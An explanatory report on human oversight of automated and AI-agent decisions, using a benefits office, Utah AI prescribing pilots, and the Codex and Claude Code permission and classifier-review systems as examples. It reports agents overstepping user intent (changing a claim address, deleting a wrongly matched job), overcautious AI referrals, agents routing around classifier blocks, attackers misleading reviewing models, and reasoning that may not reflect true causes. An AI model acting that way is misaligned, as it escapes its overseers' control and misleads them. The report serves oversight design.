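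A more serious problem is that averages don't show who bears the errors. Suppose 100 of the 500 flags concern people with very common names, and 60 of those are wrong, as are 40 of the other 400. Caseworkers catch 34 of the 40 but only 6 of the 60, because two people with the same name are hard to tell apart on the screen. The overall catch rate is still 40%, and the formula still gives 160. Yet 54 people with common names wrongly lose their payments, compared with 6 people in the larger group. If a few surnames are common in one ethnic community, that community will bear most of the mistakes.

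The office can estimate the error rate for each group and set a limit that no group may exceed, whatever the average is. This requires larger audits, since a sample of 50 flags would contain only about ten people with common names.

The catch rate is also the value an office is least likely to know, since few organisations plant known errors to measure it. Without it, the office can still identify some reviews that cost more than they save. Each wrong flag caught saves 2,000 and each review costs 25, so at least one review in 80 has to catch a wrong flag to cover the cost. With 500 flags a month, reviewers have to catch at least seven. If caseworkers reverse only three flags a month, the review can't cover its cost, even if all three reversals are right.

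### Confidence thresholds

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and the EDPS recommends showing it to users. An organisation can set a threshold, let the software handle cases that score above it and send the rest to a person.

The cost test suggests that caseworkers should review any flag with a confidence score below about 95%, because review saves more than it costs only when more than about 4.9% of flags are wrong. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the flags scored at 95% are right. It also assumes that caseworkers are equally good at catching errors at every score.

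The threshold fails when the system gives wrong matches high scores. The matching software compares names and birth dates, so a stranger who shares both with the claimant scores as a perfect match. Suppose 350 of the 500 flags score above 95%, and 70 of them are wrong for this reason. The other 150 include the remaining 30 wrong flags. If caseworkers review only those 150 and catch 40% of the errors, they catch 12 of the month's 100 wrong flags, instead of the 40 they would catch by reviewing all 500. Reviews and corrections both fall by 70%, as they would if the office picked 150 flags at random. Raising the threshold to 99% won't help if the false matches score 99.9%.

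To find such errors, the office needs signals that don't come from the score. For example, a case could be flagged to a caseworker whenever addresses differ, however confident the software is. Utah's prescribing pilots, in which AI systems renew or issue prescriptions, use similar triggers. The system must hand the case to a person if the patient's identity or record doesn't match, and a patient can ask for a person without giving a reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases.

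The office should also audit a random sample of the flags that skip review. If the scores were calibrated, an average of at most two or three flags in a sample of 50 scored above 95% would be wrong. In this example about ten would be wrong, which is enough to show that the scores are not calibrated.

The procedure that the EDPS recommends for resolving disagreements also applies when a caseworker disagrees with a system that reports a high confidence score. Outside evidence, such as a payslip, should resolve the disagreement rather than the score, which comes from the match the caseworker is disputing.

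Sending too many cases to people is a smaller problem, but it uses up their time. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah, recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians judged 31% of those referrals overcautious, according to a summary reposted by Human Progress. Those overcautious referrals made up about 9% of all cases, which seems reasonable for a new medical system.

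### Staged release in Utah

An organisation can also reduce human review gradually, as evidence about the system accumulates. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its app to issue initial prescriptions for acne. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The software then assesses the acne and selects a treatment, but it issues prescriptions directly only after the pilot's first stage.

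The software then performs all four functions, but only within narrow limits. It can choose only from a pre-approved list of creams and other skin treatments, none taken by mouth. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

The stages below follow ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which relies on the company's own account.

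| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Four weeks | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Eight weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | A physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

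ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages differently from the table, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's description matches the table. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot can also go backwards, which many staged plans don't provide for. If there is a critical failure or a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

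### What 100 clean cases can prove

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the software's true error rate were q, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be (1−q)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 3%. The state could therefore be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%, but it couldn't rule out 2%. Software with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 100 prescriptions about 37% of the time.

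| Cases without an error | Error rate is probably below | Errors still possible in the next 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A run of 100 cases without an error can be enough to move one system to the next stage but not another, because some errors do more harm. Giving 300 patients the wrong acne cream would be a nuisance, and most could stop using it, but wrongly stopping 300 benefit payments would be a scandal.

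These limits also depend on later cases resembling the early ones. The state's earlier agreement with Doctronic let the company seek to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the number of drugs at 192, so some might have reached the next stage after hardly any cases. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications.

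Software updates cause a similar problem. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health policy and law professor at Stanford, warned that vendors may be able to change an AI system substantially after a customer has accepted it, without the same scrutiny. If an update changes how the software chooses a treatment, the count of clean cases should start again.

Nolla's target is less strict than 100 cases with no disagreements. With five disagreements in 100, the long-run rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 11%. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's claim that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but automation bias may have inflated that figure.

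Whether Doctronic would meet a 95% agreement target depends on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare reported that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic recommended, and that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. Only the second figure would meet the target. Regulators should therefore define agreement before the first case. The figures come from a small sample, and the physicians supplied them.

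In the first stage, meeting the target of no serious adverse events is weak evidence that the software is safe, because the result also depends on two physicians who can remove a dangerous prescription before it reaches a patient. The number of prescriptions the physicians rejected, and their reasons, would show more about the software itself. Patients first depend on the software alone in the second stage, when a physician may review a prescription up to a week afterwards.

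The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the whole approach. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) cites medical scholars who argue that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The review is episodic by design, and a 10% sample will miss a patient with a wrong prescription nine times out of ten unless she reports a problem. The arrangement still seems acceptable for mild acne, because the patient can stop the treatment and message a physician at no extra cost. Utah's Medical Board has also raised concerns about how the state supervises the prescribing pilots. The acne app may also need federal approval as a medical device, a requirement the state can't waive.

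The benefits office could copy the first stage for stopping payments, but not the second, because mistakes noticed late could do more harm. If a physician notices after six days that a cream is too strong, the patient has perhaps had a week of sore skin. But if a caseworker takes six days to notice that the wages belonged to someone else, the claimant may not get the money in time to pay the rent.

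The opposite decision would suit the second stage, where the office could let software clear flags when the addresses differ and the claimant has sent a payslip that contradicts the wage record. Caseworkers would approve the first few hundred clearances before they took effect, then check later ones afterwards, and eventually check only a random sample. A wrong clearance would cost the office about 300 on the figures above. The claimant would keep her money during the check, though she could still lose it if the office later demanded it back.

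## What changes when an AI agent carries out the steps?

The benefits office's software runs the same steps in the same order for every claim, so the office can decide in advance which steps to record and which to review. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database search or an email program. It chooses each tool call after seeing what the previous one returned, so its steps have no fixed order. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents.

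Suppose the office asks an agent to check whether it overpaid claim 101. The name, birth date and address all match, so the agent compares the wages with the claim and proposes stopping the payment. On the next claim, the addresses differ. The agent searches the housing register, emails the employer and then changes the address on the claim. Nobody at the office planned that change, and it may send the claimant's next letter to the wrong address.

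*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes an AI agent's sequence of steps as partly generated while it runs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked to investigate a failed software release reads files, uses credentials and changes settings, none of which was mentioned in the request.

### Listing tools instead of steps

The office can list the tools it gives an agent and what each one can change, even though it can't list every path the agent might take. An agent can't close a claim unless it has a tool for closing claims or a broader one, such as full access to the database, that lets it do so indirectly. General-purpose tools are therefore the hardest to control.

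The log needs an entry for every tool call, including searches that change nothing. In the fixed pipeline, an auditor knows which wage database the matching software read because it always reads the same one. With an agent, the auditor can find that out only from the log. Each entry also needs the details that determine the call's effect, such as the claim number, the amount and the dates.

Approvals have to depend on the kind of action, because its place in the sequence isn't known in advance. A rule that a caseworker must approve every stopped payment works however the agent arrived at the proposal. But checking calls one at a time can miss a harmful combination. Tallam gives the example of an agent that has read confidential material and then tries to send a message outside the organisation. The same message might be harmless in another session, so the check has to consider what the agent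 has already read. In the benefits office, an agent that has opened a claimant's medical notes should probably no longer be able to email her employer.

### What two coding agents record, and when they ask

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and run software on a programmer's computer. Both companies have published a good deal about how these tools handle permission.

According to OpenAI (2026), Codex can export a log of the user's prompts, the decision on each approval request, the results of tool calls, and the network connections it was allowed or refused. OpenAI's security staff use this log to interpret alerts. An ordinary security tool shows that a file changed, while the Codex log also shows what the user had asked for. These records still come from OpenAI's own product, so an auditor would also want an independent record, as with the email agent.

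By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain folders and run commands but can't freely use the network. OpenAI offers three common settings, in which Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never asks. A user who gets a request can approve that one action or the same type of action for the whole session.

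Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the project folder because programmers can review and undo those edits. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks most other actions, such as web requests and system commands. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the user.

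Codex has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases, so it interrupted a person three times instead of 720.

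### How carefully people read permission prompts

Both companies moved to automatic review partly because they doubted that users were reading the prompts. The figures below come from the companies' own data and tests.

| Who decided | What they decided on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Requests to carry out a single action | Refused 3% |
| Claude Code users | Plans for a whole task | Refused 39% |
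| 1,053 paid testers | One planted dangerous command each | Stopped 13.6% |
| Claude Code's classifier | The same planted commands | Stopped 89% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Stopped 83% |
| Codex's reviewing model | Invented actions of that kind | Stopped 90.3% |

A 3% refusal rate is ambiguous, like any override rate, because most commands are safe. The experiment with testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence for the effect of repetition, which the medical experiments couldn't test.

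The testers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. If both had checked every command, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have checked less carefully than someone protecting a real database. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the gap may partly reflect different users and tasks.

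Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own tests that human and AI attackers could mislead Codex's reviewing model into approving commands. The reviewing model also doesn't review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

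These classifiers look for actions that are destructive or that nobody authorised. If the benefits office has authorised the agent to stop payments, stopping one because of a stranger's wages is neither. It would look routine, so the office can't assume that a classifier would catch 89% of its wrong matches. The office also has to log whether a person, a fixed rule or another model gave each approval. If all three appear as "approved", an auditor can't tell how many decisions a person made.

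### Tiers for approval and tiers for recording

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for agents that help banks' security teams. It sorts actions into three tiers by type, severity, reversibility and the agent's confidence. The last column applies the scheme to the benefits office.

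| Tier | Actions | What the agent needs | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible searches, sorting and summaries | Nothing | Fetching a wage record |
| 2 | Medium-impact or uncertain actions, reversible containment, draft notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature | Drafting a letter that asks for payslips |
| 3 | Severe or hard-to-reverse actions, and those that affect customers or bind the organisation legally | A named person's explicit approval, with a recorded justification | Stopping a payment |

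Anything the agent writes to the organisation's long-term memory needs at least Tier 2 approval, because later reasoning will rely on it. This matches the condition that a step is consequential if it determines what later steps will do. In the benefits office, the rule would cover a note saying that two records belong to the same woman.

In the paper's worked example, the agent examines an email, apparently from a client, requesting a transfer of €184,000. It concludes with 71% confidence that someone is impersonating the client. It recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator, and the scheme places both actions in Tier 2 because it treats both as reversible. But holding a payment also affects a customer, which is a reason to place it in Tier 3. If the email is genuine, the hold may cause the client to miss a deadline, and releasing the money later wouldn't undo that.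 An organisation that adopts the scheme should state which criterion takes priority when the two conflict.

A bigger weakness is that the main agent chooses the tier, so an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether the action needs approval. The benefits office should use ordinary software to assign each tool a fixed tier and let the agent move an action only to a stricter one. Fatouros and colleagues have specified tests of the design but have not yet run them.

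FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, instead uses four tiers to set how much an organisation records about a whole use of an agent.

| FINOS tier | Suggested for | What the organisation records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work that people check | Basic security events, and a document justifying the minimal records |
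| 1 | Moderate stakes | Inputs, tool calls and results, in enough detail to reproduce what happened |
| 2 | Decisions that affect customers or need an explanation | The above, plus reasoning written before each tool call |
| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | The above, plus the full context, in a tamper-evident log |

The schemes differ most over harmless-looking actions. Fatouros and colleagues let the agent fetch a record without approval, but they still log the search. Under FINOS Tier 0, human control replaces the detailed log. That may suit code that a colleague will review before anyone uses it, and it avoids storing sensitive data. It would be a poor choice where the human control consists of permission prompts, because the testers stopped so few dangerous commands. FINOS says that Tiers 0 and 1 don't meet the AI Act's logging requirement for high-risk uses.

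The benefits office needs both kinds of tier. It should log every search, because a wrong wage record can decide the case, and require a caseworker's approval only for the few actions that affect a claimant.

### Whose authority the agent is using

An agent usually acts for someone, so the log has to record the grant of permission it acted under as well as the account it used. The grant should name the user who gave it, the agent that received it and its scope. For claim 101, caseworker 17 might permit the overpayment agent only to stop the June payment, and only until 6 p.m. on 4 June.

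The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on how to do this. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) was last revised on 6 July 2026. An IETF working group then adopted the text as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, and version 00 was current when Zhao examined it in September. IETF (2026) describes the July text as applying existing standards instead of defining new protocols. One of those standards is OAuth, which many websites use when a person gives one service access to their account on another.

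The email case followed this draft. A "yes" in the agent's chat window does not authorise an action unless a separate authorisation server also grants it. Audit records must be tamper-evident and let someone reconstruct what the agent did and what authority it had.

Zhao points out that the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A benefits office that recorded only those fields could show that someone had authorised an agent to stop a payment, but not which payment. The draft also leaves each organisation to write its own policy on what needs approval. It remains unfinished and creates no legal duty.

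Authority gets harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Tallam proposes that each agent should have only the permissions that everyone before it also has. Suppose a caseworker can read wages, send letters and stop payments. She lets a planning agent read wages and send letters, and it passes a task to a second agent whose own settings allow it to read wages and stop payments. All three share only the permission to read wages, so the second agent can't stop a payment, although it could if the system checked only that agent's settings.

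The same difficulty appears in Claude Code. When the main agent delegates a task, the helper receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at handover, and check the helper's actions again before the helper returns its results.

Anthropic also found that in most cases where the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In another incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A grant that identified the exact job would have stopped the agent. The same kind of mistake occurs in the benefits office's wage matching.

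### Approving each action or a batch

Suppose the agent makes 20 tool calls for each of the 500 monthly flags. A caseworker who spent ten seconds approving each call would need about 28 hours for all 10,000, and by the end she would probably be approving them without reading. In the same time she could spend more than three minutes on each of 500 proposed stops.

The office can safely approve the searches as a batch if it limits the batch. For example, it could let the agent read wage records for these 500 claims until Friday. Software can enforce that limit without further questions. But if the office approved "all confirmed overpayments" in advance, the agent would decide which claims were in the batch.

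With coding agents, approval for a batch of actions can easily become approval for almost any action. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python". This permission looks specific but is nearly unlimited, because a Python program can do almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores such rules.

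Users can also approve a batch of steps by approving a plan. They refuse plans at a much higher rate, which suggests that they think about them more, perhaps because plans are readable and come up less often. But users may also refuse a plan because they want a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. If the agent departs from the plan after the first search, the approval should lapse.

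Some users supervise by watching instead of approving. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, and another reason was that the agent was slow.

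Watching also works only if the person can step in before the harm occurs or undo it afterwards. Anthropic used an AI model to estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. But nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where things are unusually easy to undo. A caseworker who watches an agent stop a payment an hour before the payment run may still have time to intervene, but not if she reads the log the next morning.

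For the benefits office, this points to batches for searches and routine letters, while each stopped payment still needs its own approval.

### What the agent's written reasoning adds

Many agents can write out their reasoning before they act. Logging this text can give an auditor information that the entry for a tool call leaves out. For example, if the agent wrote "addresses differ, but name and birth date are enough", the auditor can see which assumption to check. FINOS asks for the reasoning before each tool call, which at least prevents the agent from making up a justification after seeing the result.

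The text may still not describe what caused the action. The same model produces both the explanation and the tool call, and nothing in that process guarantees the explanation is accurate. The agent might have proposed the stop because of the claimant's surname and written only about her wages. Some companies also hide part of their models' reasoning from customers. FINOS says organisations using such models can't fully reach Tier 3 and should document the gap.

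Anthropic hides the agent's written reasoning from the classifier because the agent might persuasively justify a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier also did worse at spotting overreaching actions when it could see the agent's text and the results of the agent's tool calls. The company considers monitoring the reasoning a useful addition, since it may reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless.

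The benefits office could test a stated reason by copying the claim, changing only the fact that the agent cited, and running the agent again several times. If the agent still proposed stopping the payment after the wages were removed from the copy, the wages can't have been the whole reason. This takes too long to do for every case but would work on a sample.

A record is more trustworthy when fixed rules determine the decision. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a prototype that records the rules applied, the options considered and the reasons for each rejection. Its records contained answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log of permitted and refused requests contained answers to two. Chernov chose the questions, so the score mainly shows what the format contains. More usefully, an auditor can run the rules again and get the same decision. The office should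 therefore have ordinary software check the wage limit and the caseworker's authority, and label the agent's reasoning in the log as the agent's own account.

### What the UK regulator is asking

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, turned its attention to AI agents on 8 October 2026. It had contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

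On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests under six themes. Eight concern transparency, including summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used. Under security, the ICO asks about tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity and actions. It also asks how logging can support decisions made in several stages, and what developers should tell the organisations that use their agents.

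These questions are not yet requirements. The ICO says its earlier report on agents isn't guidance either, but it is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it expects to have implications for agents. Existing law applies in the meantime. If a British benefits office let an agent stop payments with only a classifier's approval, each decision to stop payments would count as solely automated, and the safeguards in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would apply.
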